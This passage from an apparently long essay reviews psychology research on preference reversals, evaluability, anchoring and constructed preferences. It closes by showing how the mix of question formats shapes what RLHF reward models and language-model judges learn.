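People also give different reasons in the two tasks. In a 1993 experiment by Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, participants tended to choose an improvement in air quality over a computer upgrade but to put a higher cash value on the upgrade, and 41% reversed in this way. Slovic interprets this as a sign that clean air is the nobler choice, while a computer brings prices to mind. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, suggest another possibility for a version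 with a video recorder. Choosing the recorder over clean air for all of Denver looks selfish, but people who name a sum for clean air may think only of the air they breathe themselves. If so, participants could answer accurately about the city in one task and about their own lives in the other, and still seem to reverse. That would make this weaker evidence against procedure invariance than the road programmes, where both tasks concerned the same public decision.

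### Matching bets by probability or by prize

For bets, the prominence effect predicts the same reversals as scale compatibility. If probability is the prominent attribute, it should count more in choice than in pricing, because pricing is a kind of matching.

To separate the effect of the response unit from that of the task, Tversky, Slovic and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the unit. They gave people pairs of H and L bets with one figure missing and had some fill in a probability and others a payoff. Everyone was matching, so the difference between choice and matching could not affect the comparison. Scale compatibility implies that people who answer with a probability will give more weight to probability, which favours the H bet, and those who answer in dollars will give more weight to the prize. The answers favoured the H bet 73% of the time when people matched probabilities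 and 49% when they matched payoffs.

The engineering candidates provide the opposite test, because both of their attributes are scores and the unit of the answer gives no obvious advantage to either. Choice and matching still disagreed by 31 points. The two effects therefore seem to be distinct, though they push in the same direction in an ordinary choice-and-pricing experiment with bets.

### Patients, costs and foreign civilians

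In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) tested the effect in medical decisions. They used Slovic's 1975 design with 1,217 Swedish adults, who took the role of a healthcare professional. In one scenario, about a thousand cancer patients needed treatment. One treatment cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1% of those who received it. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it equally attractive. A second scenario, about patients with a herniated disc, compared a treatment that carried a 2% risk of paralysis with one that carried no risk.

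Later in the same survey, after some unrelated questions, the participants saw both scenarios again with their own figures filled in and had to choose a treatment in each. They took the safer treatment 90% of the time in the cancer scenario and 94% of the time in the other. Persson and colleagues repeated the study with members of an international society for health priority setting, most of whom had worked in the field. They chose the safer treatment 81% and 86% of the time, so expertise reduced the effect only a little.

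These high percentages come from choices at the point where each person had claimed to be indifferent, so even a slight leaning towards safety would be enough to decide the choice. The study therefore shows how many people leaned that way but not how much more they would have paid, as Persson and colleagues acknowledge. The road-safety problem is more informative about the size of the effect, because its costs were fixed in advance and most people's matching answers implied the opposite choice.

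Persson and colleagues excluded anyone who gave the safe treatment a cost no higher than the risky one's, which left 660 of the 1,217 Swedish adults in the cancer scenario. They think most of the excluded answers were protests against putting a price on health. That is plausible, but it means close to half the sample did not do the matching task as intended. The safer treatment also always carried no risk, so the effect might be weaker in a choice between risks of 1% and 2%.

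Erlandsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in moral judgements. Their participants considered pairs of medical projects. If one project would save 100 women, for example, they filled in how many men the other would have to save to be equally attractive. Between 88% and 95% of participants treated men and women as equally valuable. When the same people later had to choose between projects they had matched, more than 80% helped the women. They also tended to favour children over adults, and patients from their own country over foreigners, even when the project they chose would save fewer people.

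The result for men and women is not quite a reversal. A participant who thinks that all lives count equally will naturally write 100, but a forced choice makes her break the tie, and a faint preference is enough to do that. A record of the choices alone would show that a large majority put women first, but not that nearly all of these people had called the two groups equal.

A bolder application concerns governments that say they value civilian lives abroad but do little to protect them. Slovic, Gregory and colleagues suggest that national security is the prominent attribute when senior officials discuss humanitarian crises, and that it crowds out the aim of protecting civilians when they decide. In *Countering the Prominence Effect*, Delaney and Slovic address the lawyers who advise the US president and propose institutional and personal steps to keep the less prominent aims in view. The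 idea is worth considering but is still a hypothesis. It relies on comparing what officials say with what they decide, and the two could also differ because officials expect intervention to fail or care less about foreign lives than they admit.

### Two dictionaries

People who match two options still see both of them. Showing people only one is a more drastic change. In joint evaluation, a person judges options side by side, as annotators do when they compare two AI responses, while in separate evaluation she judges an option by itself. Lichtenstein's student chose with both bets in front of him but bid for each one separately, so he switched between these modes as well as between kinds of answer. Choice and pricing often differ in both ways, so some reversals between them may come partly from the switch between joint and separate evaluation.

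Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, isolated the effect of judging options together or singly by asking every participant the same question, which was how much they would pay. He told 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were music students looking for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. There were two dictionaries, both from 1993. One had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and was like new except for a torn cover. A third of the questionnaire's versions described both dictionaries, and each of the others described one of them as the only music dictionary in the shop. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average answers.

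| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

Nobody had to choose or match, and every answer was a price in dollars, so neither scale compatibility nor the original prominence effect can account for the change. The side-by-side difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence was weaker for the $4 difference between people who saw only one dictionary, since a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten if the two groups did not really differ. The shift between side-by-side and single evaluation was still highly significant, and a second experiment provides stronger evidence for the single-evaluation difference.

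In one study, students set salaries for two computer programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in a language called KY. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 if that candidate had the better grades and $26,800 if that candidate had more experience. Students who saw both offered $31,200 to the candidate with better grades and $33,200 to the more experienced one.

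### What makes an attribute hard to judge alone

Hsee's explanation is that people can judge some attributes without a comparison and others only with one, a difference he calls evaluability. A torn cover is plainly a defect, but neither 10,000 nor 20,000 entries means much to someone who has never bought a music dictionary. People who see one dictionary therefore go by the cover, while those who see both learn that one has twice as many entries and give weight to the number. Evaluability has little to do with understanding the unit. A traveller knows what $50 is but may have no idea whether it is a good price for a hotel room in a country she has never visited.

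Hsee and colleagues tested the idea on a single attribute. They asked 294 students to rate an imaginary foreign applicant's potential to succeed at university, from 0 to 10, based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score. Some knew only that higher scores were better, others knew that the average was 1,250, and others knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

| What students knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
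|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no further information rated the best and worst possible scores almost alike. Those told the average could tell good scores from bad ones but distinguished little between scores on the same side of the average. Those told the full range took every difference into account. The exam was equally relevant to the applicant's prospects in all three groups, so the score's importance stayed the same while its influence on the ratings grew severalfold.

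If reversals between the modes come from evaluability, information that makes the hard-to-judge attribute easier to evaluate should remove them. Hsee tested this with two CD players, one that held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of .003%, and another that held 20 discs and had a rating of .01%. All 202 students learned that a lower rating meant better sound. Students who saw only one player offered $212 for the 5-disc player and $256 for the 20-disc one, while those who saw both offered $228 and $204. Other students also learned that most players' ratings ran from .002% to .012%, which put the 20-disc player near the bottom. These students favoured the 5-disc player in both modes. Those who saw both offered $222 for the 5-disc player and $186 for the 20-disc one, while those who saw only one offered $222 and $177, so the added information lowered the price of the 20-disc player seen alone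 by $79.

This experiment is the best evidence that evaluability differs from prominence. Learning the range of distortion ratings made the reversal disappear, though it should not change whether sound matters more than capacity. The dictionary result is less decisive because the prominence effect could be stretched to cover it, by supposing that the number of entries is the more important attribute and counts for more when the dictionaries are judged side by side.

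### How well the effects replicate

Separate evaluation can lead people to pay more for an option that contains less. Hsee (1998) asked students to value two clearance sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. Among students who saw only one set, those shown the smaller set would pay more than those shown the larger. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger. He found the same pattern with ice cream, where people judging one serving would pay more for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup than for 8 ounces in a partly filled large cup.

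A later team repeated several of these studies with 403 participants. The team's conference abstract, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025), covers three of them and reports that people who judged options separately again favoured the lesser one in each. The gaps between the groups' averages were 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, against 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. Support was weaker for the unsurprising finding that people who see both options favour the larger one. The team described the replication as "mostly successful" in the full title of *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"* (2023). A reversal requires both findings, so the new data support the effect of separate evaluation more strongly than the complete reversal.

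Not every effect of this kind has been replicated. In 1993 Eldar Shafir reported that people were more likely both to choose and to reject an option with striking good and bad features, supposedly because choosing draws attention to the good ones and rejecting to the bad ones. *Accentuation and compatibility* reports a replication of his eight problems with 1,026 people. Two problems gave results like the original, two gave the opposite and four showed nothing, and the average effect was about zero. Shafir disputes that the replication was an adequate test, but it is still a reason to ask for a replication before assuming that a particular change in format will change people's answers.

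### Whether to trust one mode over the other

The dinnerware result strongly supports joint evaluation. The larger set contained everything in the smaller one, and a buyer could have thrown the broken pieces away, so it is hard to think of a sensible preference that would make the smaller set worth more. The CD player result also supports joint evaluation. People who saw one player but knew the range of ratings agreed with people who saw both, which suggests that those who saw one player without knowing the range lacked information and did not have different tastes.

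People often compare options when they decide, but afterwards they usually experience only one. Hsee and Zhang used this point in 2004 to argue for separate evaluation, and Anvari, Olsen and colleagues set out their argument in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. If a listener can't hear the difference between distortion of .003% and .01%, comparing the two in the shop has led her to pay for something she will never notice. The argument is weaker for the dictionaries, because a student who looks up an obscure term benefits from the extra entries whether or not she remembers the smaller dictionary.

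Comparing options can also make people feel they need to justify their choice. Okada found that people tended to rate a pleasurable item above a comparable practical one when they saw each item singly, but to choose the practical one when they saw both. She attributes this reversal to the need to justify having fun. It is unclear whether the practical choice is wiser or only easier to defend.

A missing fact does not explain every disagreement between joint and separate evaluation. In 1992 Bazerman, Loewenstein and White asked people to imagine settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people saw the settlements side by side, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they judged them one at a time, 71% rated the second higher. Hsee and colleagues think that evaluability explains this too, because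 unequal treatment is easy to resent and $600 is hard to assess without a comparison. But they accept that separate evaluation may instead let people follow what they want, while comparison reminds them of what they think they should want. Telling participants the usual range of settlements might not reconcile the two answers, because they may care about both money and equal treatment.

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments don't settle whether either mode is reliable. That seems right in general, but the CD players suggest a practical check: give people relevant background information and see whether the two modes then agree. If they do, people probably lacked that information before, and the informed answer is the better one to record. If they still disagree, someone has to decide whether the comparison or the single judgement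 suits the purpose, because the answers alone can't settle it.

People can choose whether options are judged together or singly to benefit themselves. Hsee ended his 1996 paper with advice for a job candidate who can interview on the same day as her rival or on a different day. She should choose the same day if her advantage is hard to judge without a comparison, and a different day if it is obvious by itself. He gave manufacturers similar advice about whether to name a competing product in their advertisements. He wrote that the direction of the change in preference can be predicted and "can even be manipulated".

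## Whether a preference exists before the question is asked

When two ways of asking disagree about what a person prefers, wondering which one got it right assumes that she had a preference before anyone asked. Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler set out the alternatives in 1990 with a joke about three baseball umpires calling pitches. The first says, "I call them as I see them". The second says he calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic quotes the joke at the head of his review.

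The joke illustrates three views of values. On the error view, people have values much as they have a body temperature, and report them as best they can, possibly with a bias. On the direct-knowledge view, people know their values as they know the multiplication table. On the construction view, people often construct their values while answering. Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted the construction view best.

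| View | Reversals | Asking again | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Occur when two procedures have different biases | Averages out noise but leaves the bias | Brings people to the value they had all along, wherever they start |
| Direct knowledge | Occur only as occasional slips | Gives the same answer | Teaches people about the options, not about their own values |
| Construction | Occur when two procedures bring different considerations to mind | Gives the same answer if people remember the last one or work it out the same way | May settle people on a value, but which one depends on where they started |

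Reversals count heavily against the direct-knowledge view, at least for bets. A person who knows that seven times eight is 56 will say so whether she has to multiply, fill in a blank or pick from a list. Yet many people in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment made the same choice eight times but contradicted it when they had to name a value. Deciding between the error view and the construction view is harder, because both allow for reversals.

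### From varying answers to no prior preference

Slovic doesn't number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If a person has a complete preference order and answers from it, equivalent procedures will give the same order.
2. Equivalent procedures often give different orders, and they differ in systematic ways.
3. The differences come from how people work out their answers. For example, people who price a bet start from the prize, while people who choose between road programmes may look only at the number of deaths.
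4. So people do not read these preferences off a "master list". They construct them on the spot.

He limits the conclusion to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, homes and surgical treatments. People facing such options may cancel out shared features, ignore small differences, or think of a new advantage for one of them, until the decision no longer feels hard.

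The first two premises leave two possibilities. Either the person has no complete order, or she has one and something distorts her answers. The third premise is meant to favour the first possibility, but it fits the second as well. Suppose that before anyone asks, a person values the H bet more than the L bet by some amount d, which may be negative. Choosing adds a push of size c towards the H bet, and pricing adds a push of size p towards the L bet. She chooses the H bet if d + c is above zero, and prices the L bet higher if d − p is below zero. She therefore reverses whenever

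−c < d < p

If c is 2 and p is 5, any d between −2 and 5 produces a reversal. She may really prefer the H bet, prefer the L bet or be indifferent, and someone with no prior value could give the same answers. The step to the fourth premise is therefore a judgement about which explanation is better, not a deduction.

The error view has its own weakness. A bias is a departure from a correct value, and there is no independent standard for checking people's answers about their preferences. It is unclear what fact about a member of the public before the road-safety survey would make $614,000 the right price for a life and $400,000 a wrong one. If d affects only the answers it is supposed to explain, it explains little. The CD players are a better case for the error view because a missing fact explained the disagreement there.

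Some preferences are also settled before the question is asked. Someone who has loved opera for thirty years and is bored by ballet will choose the opera ticket over the ballet ticket, pay more for it and rate it higher. Slovic limits the construction view to some preferences, and it would be false if extended to all of them.

Some people fall between the opera lover and a person with no preference at all: they know what they care about but not how much of one thing they would give up for another. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggested that people's goals may be incommensurable, so that their ordering of options is only partial and there may be nothing for them to maximise. Suppose a woman thinks saving a life on the roads is worth somewhere between $300,000 and $1 million, and has no firmer opinion. She can choose the programme that costs $614,000 per extra life, then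 fill in a blank with a figure that implies $400,000, and both answers are consistent with her view. She had values before the survey, but not the exact rate of exchange she needed to fill in the blank.

On this account, procedures should agree when one option is better in every respect, or so much better in one respect that it is preferable at every trade-off rate within the person's range, and disagree otherwise.

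### Prices that follow a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), found a similar combination of firm rankings and loose prices. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning the prices. Students said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. The table gives the average maximum prices for the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

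| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Students with high numbers offered two to three and a half times as much as those with low numbers. Yet more than 95% of all the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the overall price level is arbitrary but the differences between prices make sense.

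They explain it through memory. A student may have only a range in mind, say $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. Asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she might say yes or no. If she says yes, the rare bottle must be worth more than $25 to her, and any price she names later has to fit with that too. An economist would find her answers perfectly transitive and might infer stable preferences, when she is only being consistent with her first answer.

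A shop product has a market price that a student might try to guess, so the other experiments used unpleasant experiences that nobody buys. In one, 132 people heard a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. One group then said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, a second group whether they would for 50 cents, and a third was not asked. Under the BDM procedure, everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for further sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group wanted 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group 40 cents, and the group not asked 44 cents. Everyone wanted more for longer sounds, and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

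The first offer people considered affected their prices more than the latest one. Another 44 students priced three different sounds, each after a hypothetical offer, with the offers either rising from 10 to 50 to 90 cents or falling in the reverse order. By the third sound, both groups had considered the same three offers. Those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and those who had started at 90 asked for 63, even though the latest offer was 90 cents for the first group and 10 cents for the second.

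The social security numbers did not change how people felt about the noise itself. In a version with 90 students and sounds up to ten minutes long, participants also ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking. But valuations were also arbitrary when no money was involved. In the last experiment, 59 people chose between various lengths of noise and various amounts of a drink made of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who first considered one minute of noise would tolerate an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, and those who first considered three minutes would tolerate 162. They disliked both the noise and the drink but had no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

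In a few cases, people may have no settled sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) reports three studies in which this happened.

### What later experiments did to this result

The social security experiment has not held up well. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019) gave 316 people in Amsterdam a bottle of wine each and had them roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Because they had rolled the die themselves, they knew the price was random. Those with above-median rolls asked for only 5% more than the others, a difference well within chance.

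Ioannidis and colleagues then compared 19 studies that used real payments. The starting number affected valuations when participants could have thought it hinted at the price, but not when it was plainly random. Social security numbers count as possible hints, since about a third of participants in an earlier study by Chapman and Johnson said they had thought the number was informative. However, the plainly random group includes only the Amsterdam experiment and one paper by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis.

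At least one reported failure to replicate anchoring is disputed. When Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated one of the original studies, people who saw the higher number gave valuations 29% above those who saw the lower one. They called this a failure to replicate, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, on the blog Data Colada, that the result was entirely consistent with the original. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 effects on numerical judgements of all kinds. They found a large average influence of about 0.8 standard deviations, but a weaker influence or none when the number was random or when participants had incentives. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, those who felt they knew more about a subject were less affected.

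If the students took their number as a hint about shop prices, it may have changed their bids even though they knew quite well how much they wanted a keyboard. A sensible buyer wouldn't pay $56 for something the shop next door sells for $20. The most famous result in *Coherent Arbitrariness* is therefore weaker evidence for the construction view than it once seemed.

The effect of the order in which people priced the sounds is better evidence, and this criticism does not apply to it. In the experiment with 90 students, some priced sounds of 100, 300 and 600 seconds in that order, and others priced them in reverse. Those who began with the 600-second sound asked for $5.16 for it, and those who began with the 100-second sound asked for $3.78, so people wanted only about a third more for six times as much noise. After that, people adjusted from their own first answer. The students who priced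 the 600-second sound last wanted $7.15 for it, and those who priced the 100-second sound last wanted $2.01. Everyone priced the 300-second sound second, but those who had started with the 100-second sound asked for $5.56, and the others asked for $3.65. The groups differed only in which sound they priced first, not in any outside number. If people had a stable value for each sound and the procedure measured it with random error, the order should not matter. This is a single experiment, though, and it deserves a large replication more than the work on wine and keyboards did.

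### Discovering a preference or remembering an answer

Charles Plott set out with Grether to discredit the reversal experiments, but in 1979 they wrote that reversals seemed to imply that no principle of optimisation lies behind even simple choices. Plott proposed a way to keep such a principle in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care in order to discover them. This is a version of the error view in which errors diminish with experience. The auctions in which reversals faded after five rounds are the kind of evidence that would support it.

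But fading reversals show only that a person's bids and choices have come to agree with each other. To show discovery, people who start in different places should arrive at the same value. Ariely and colleagues tested this with an auction for unpleasant sounds, in groups of six to eight. The three lowest bidders listened to the sound and received the fourth-lowest bid. Within each group, bids drew closer together over nine rounds. Between groups, they did not. People who had first considered $1 earned 59 cents per sound on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents earned 8. Each market settled on a price of its own. (The experimenter had supplied the first number here, so participants could have read something into it.)

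Trading had a similar effect on the Amsterdam wine drinkers, whose prices had shown no sign of being influenced by the dice. A person's price differed from their group's average by €2.06 before trading and €1.64 afterwards. Ioannidis and colleagues note that participants may have been learning what the bottle cost in the shops. If so, they were learning about the wine rather than their own preferences.

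In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) take a position between Plott's and Slovic's. They describe an expectant father who has never bought a pushchair and notices that some are heavy and others light. He has to construct a preference because he cannot tell whether weight means stability or a sore back. A mother who has owned a heavy pushchair already has a preference and looks only at light ones.

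Their first study gave 84 students twenty rounds of practice with unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, length and reward. Some students only read descriptions, and others also heard the sounds. A third group made easy choices, in which one sound was clearly the better deal, and a fourth made hard choices with real trade-offs. All the students then made the same 45 choices, and those who had practised on trade-offs had developed stable preferences fastest. This result fits Plott's hypothesis and the construction view equally well, since both predict that preferences become stable with experience. The students may have found out how much loudness bothered them, as Plott's hypothesis suggests, or they may have made up a rule and kept to it, as the construction view suggests.

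*Constructing Preferences from Memory*, by Weber and Johnson, argues that people work out their preferences by putting questions to their memory, so a preference is neither fixed nor built from nothing each time. The order of the questions matters because the first things people recall can block the rest. An owner pricing her house thinks first of what is good about it, while a buyer may start with the drawbacks. Recalling something also makes it easier to recall later and can alter the memory itself, so asking about a preference may change it. In one set of studies the paper cites, people who answered a single question about whether they meant to buy a personal computer were about a third more likely to have bought one months later. A defender of the error view could say that the question only reminded them of something they already wanted.

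Constructed preferences don't always last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had 28 students rate features of a job, such as a cubicle or a 35-minute commute, before they saw any offers. The students then chose between two offers, one with a private office and a short commute, the other with better pay and more holiday. By the time they had decided, their ratings had risen for the features of the job they chose and fallen for those of the other, which made the decision look easier than it was. The ratings returned to their original levels within a week, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment with 82 students. In the first experiment, the students also came to regard the weak points of their chosen job as less important, and most of that shift remained a week later.

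This result seems to contradict the experiments with sounds, in which people's first answers persisted. The students may have returned to their earlier ratings because they already had some feelings about cubicles and commuting, whereas people pricing ten minutes of screaming had only their earlier prices to go by. Simon and colleagues also told the students that both employers had moved out of state, so the students no longer had a reason to defend their choice.

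### The search for an error-free preference

Economists who advise governments usually want to give people what they prefer, and preference reversals make that hard. A common response is to treat some of a person's answers as mistakes and reconstruct what she would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification. They object that it treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions.

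The road programmes show why this is a problem. If the woman filling in the form had perfect arithmetic, a perfect memory and unlimited time, she would make no slips, but these advantages alone would not determine how many dollars she should spend on saving a life. The purifier has assumed that she already has an answer beneath her errors.

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) separates the critique into three charges and questions all of them: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that economists have little evidence about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose rather than satisfy preferences they never expressed. The charges can be judged separately, because a purified preference could be a useful guide for policy even if no part of the mind contains it, just as the average family size can be useful to a planner even if no family is that size.

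*The Econ within or the Econ above* develops the most promising reply by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is about how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether her attitudes fit together, for instance whether her preferences are transitive. If a purified preference is one she would hold once her attitudes were coherent, the economist can apply coherence as a standard from outside, without assuming that a hidden agent within her already holds that preference.

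That deals with the trapped agent, but coherence alone often leaves several ways to repair a conflict. Lichtenstein's student could become consistent by lowering his bid for the L bet or by choosing it, and he saw no reason to do either. With the dinnerware, nearly every sensible repair favors the larger set. Purification works when the possible repairs agree, but when they differ, an economist who picks one is adding his own judgment.

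### Distorting an answer or helping to form one

Suppose a transport ministry favours the more expensive of two road programmes, and therefore asks the public to choose between them instead of asking for a missing cost. On the error view, the public already had a value, and the ministry knowingly used a method that recorded a different one. A better method could in principle reveal the discrepancy. On the direct-knowledge view, the trick should hardly work, because people would see that the result was not what they wanted.

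On the construction view, the public had no exact figure for the ministry to misreport, and the ministry helped form one by asking. This does not excuse the ministry, but the complaint is now about its conduct rather than inaccuracy. The issue is why it chose that question and whether people knew that a different one would have led them to a different answer.

Slovic describes one attempt to define good conduct in eliciting preferences, which concerns surveys where economists ask people what they would pay to protect a wetland or clean up a river. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in 1993 that the designers of these surveys should act as "architects" who help people build a value they can defend, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. They recommended breaking a decision into parts, having people weigh each part, and combining the results by an open method. This is more honest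 than presenting a single question as neutral, though the designer still chooses the parts.

The philosopher Douglas MacLean made the other attempt, writing about informed consent in medicine. Doctors are supposed to lay out the facts and leave the decision to the patient. But if the patient forms her preference while the doctor is describing the options, he cannot avoid influencing her, and he may not notice if he thinks he is only passing on information. MacLean gave no simple rule, but he thought the doctor should help deliberately without dominating, which takes a longer conversation than usual.

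Even when a question helps construct a preference, it can also distort it. The woman who would spend between $300,000 and $1 million to save a life has her preference distorted by a question that leads her to $20,000, a figure outside anything she believes. A question that leads her to $614,000 helps settle something that was open within her range. But she may then remember that figure and build on it, as people did with their first price for a noise. She could defend it sincerely a year later, and asking her the same question again would only confirm it.

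## What a reward model learns when answers depend on the question

Because a reward model usually has no term for the format of a question, the mix of formats in its data can decide which option it scores higher. The 1990 data on bets, in which participants chose the H bet in 74% of cases but put the higher price on it in only 34%, provide an example. If a share s of the comparisons favours the H bet, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when

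r(H) − r(L) = ln(s / (1 − s))

| Data | Share favouring the H bet | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 74% | +1.05 |
| Price comparisons only | 34% | −0.66 |
| Equal mix | 54% | +0.16 |

This counts every other price comparison as a win for the L bet. An engineer who collected only choices would conclude that people prefer the H bet, and one who collected only prices would conclude the opposite. If a fraction m of the data comes from choices and the rest from prices, the H bet wins a share of 0.34 + 0.40m, so the learned preference switches from L to H when m exceeds 0.4. A team that replaced some of its choice questions with pricing questions could reverse the learned preference, even if people answered each type of question as before.

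More data of the same kind doesn't correct this. Ten thousand choices would put the gap at 1.05 with a standard error of about 0.02, and ten thousand price comparisons would put it at −0.66 with similar precision. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general result that explains why in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Fitting the Bradley-Terry model finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the shares in the data, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. With enough data, the fit recovers scores that reproduce those shares if such scores exist, and the closest approximation otherwise. Either way, the scores reflect whatever mix of questions went into the dataset. The engineer can't detect the problem from a poor fit on these two bets, because for a single pair some reward gap matches any share exactly.

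Optimisation then magnifies the gap. In RLHF, the language model that maximises the score minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β). If a model starts out recommending the two bets equally often and β is 0.1, it ends up recommending the H bet 83% of the time with the mixed data. It recommends the H bet almost always with choices alone, and the L bet almost always with prices alone.

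### Ratings against rankings

Those bets are an extreme case, because the experimenters had matched them to produce reversals. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for the same conflict in ordinary feedback on AI responses. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions of the kind people give an assistant. Annotators rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Separately, they compared responses in pairs and could call a pair equal. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, gave most of the feedback, and people contributed about 6,000 judgements.

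To compare the formats, Bansal and colleagues turned the ratings into rankings, so that a response rated 5 beats one rated 4 and two responses rated 5 tie. The converted ratings differed from the direct comparisons for 59.4% of the 500 pairs that people judged and 58% of the 42,000 that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, though most of the differences involved ties.

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
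| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Only the last row shows preference reversals. They are still fairly common among pairs with a winner in both formats, at about 34% for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The 60% figure is not good evidence that people answered differently because the format changed. Bansal and colleagues also checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority view of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above by the same rule gives 63.1% agreement between people's ratings and their comparisons, so a change of format went with about as much disagreement as a change of annotator. This check is rough because the study may have combined annotators differently in the two calculations, and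 it doesn't apply to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which gave both kinds of answer itself.

The reversals also have no clear direction. In one example, annotators who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense one down. The paper's abstract mentions an opposite case, in which density was rated higher but accuracy was preferred in the comparison. With the bets, by contrast, one kind of reversal was about eleven times as common as the other.

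The study's second result is harder to explain by disagreement between annotators. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People then judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

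| Reward model trained on | When people compared responses | When people rated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The system trained on comparisons won easily when people compared responses, but the system trained on ratings led by 0.7 points when people rated them. With only 553 instructions, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the data show that a clear lead disappeared but don't establish that it reversed. That is still a problem for a developer who has to decide which system to release. The two reward models also used different training formulas, but the pattern persisted when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons before training.

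### Coarse scales and close pairs

Developers increasingly use language models as judges instead of people. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores these judges gave to single responses with their judgments of pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two conflicted for 23.3% of pairs. This count also includes ties, and the paper attributes much of the conflict to the five-point scale. Suppose a judge assigns one response a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5, and another a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3. Both responses get a 4, although their average scores are 4.4 and 3.6.

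Wang and colleagues had the judge use a finer scale, averaged the possible scores weighted by their probabilities instead of taking the most likely score, and used the judge's probabilities to settle close comparisons too. Conflicts fell to 14.9%. Crude measurement therefore explains more than a third of the original conflict, and it probably also causes conflicts when people rate on a seven-point scale. Conflicts caused by a scale with too few steps are measurement error, so explaining them doesn't require a theory of constructed preference.

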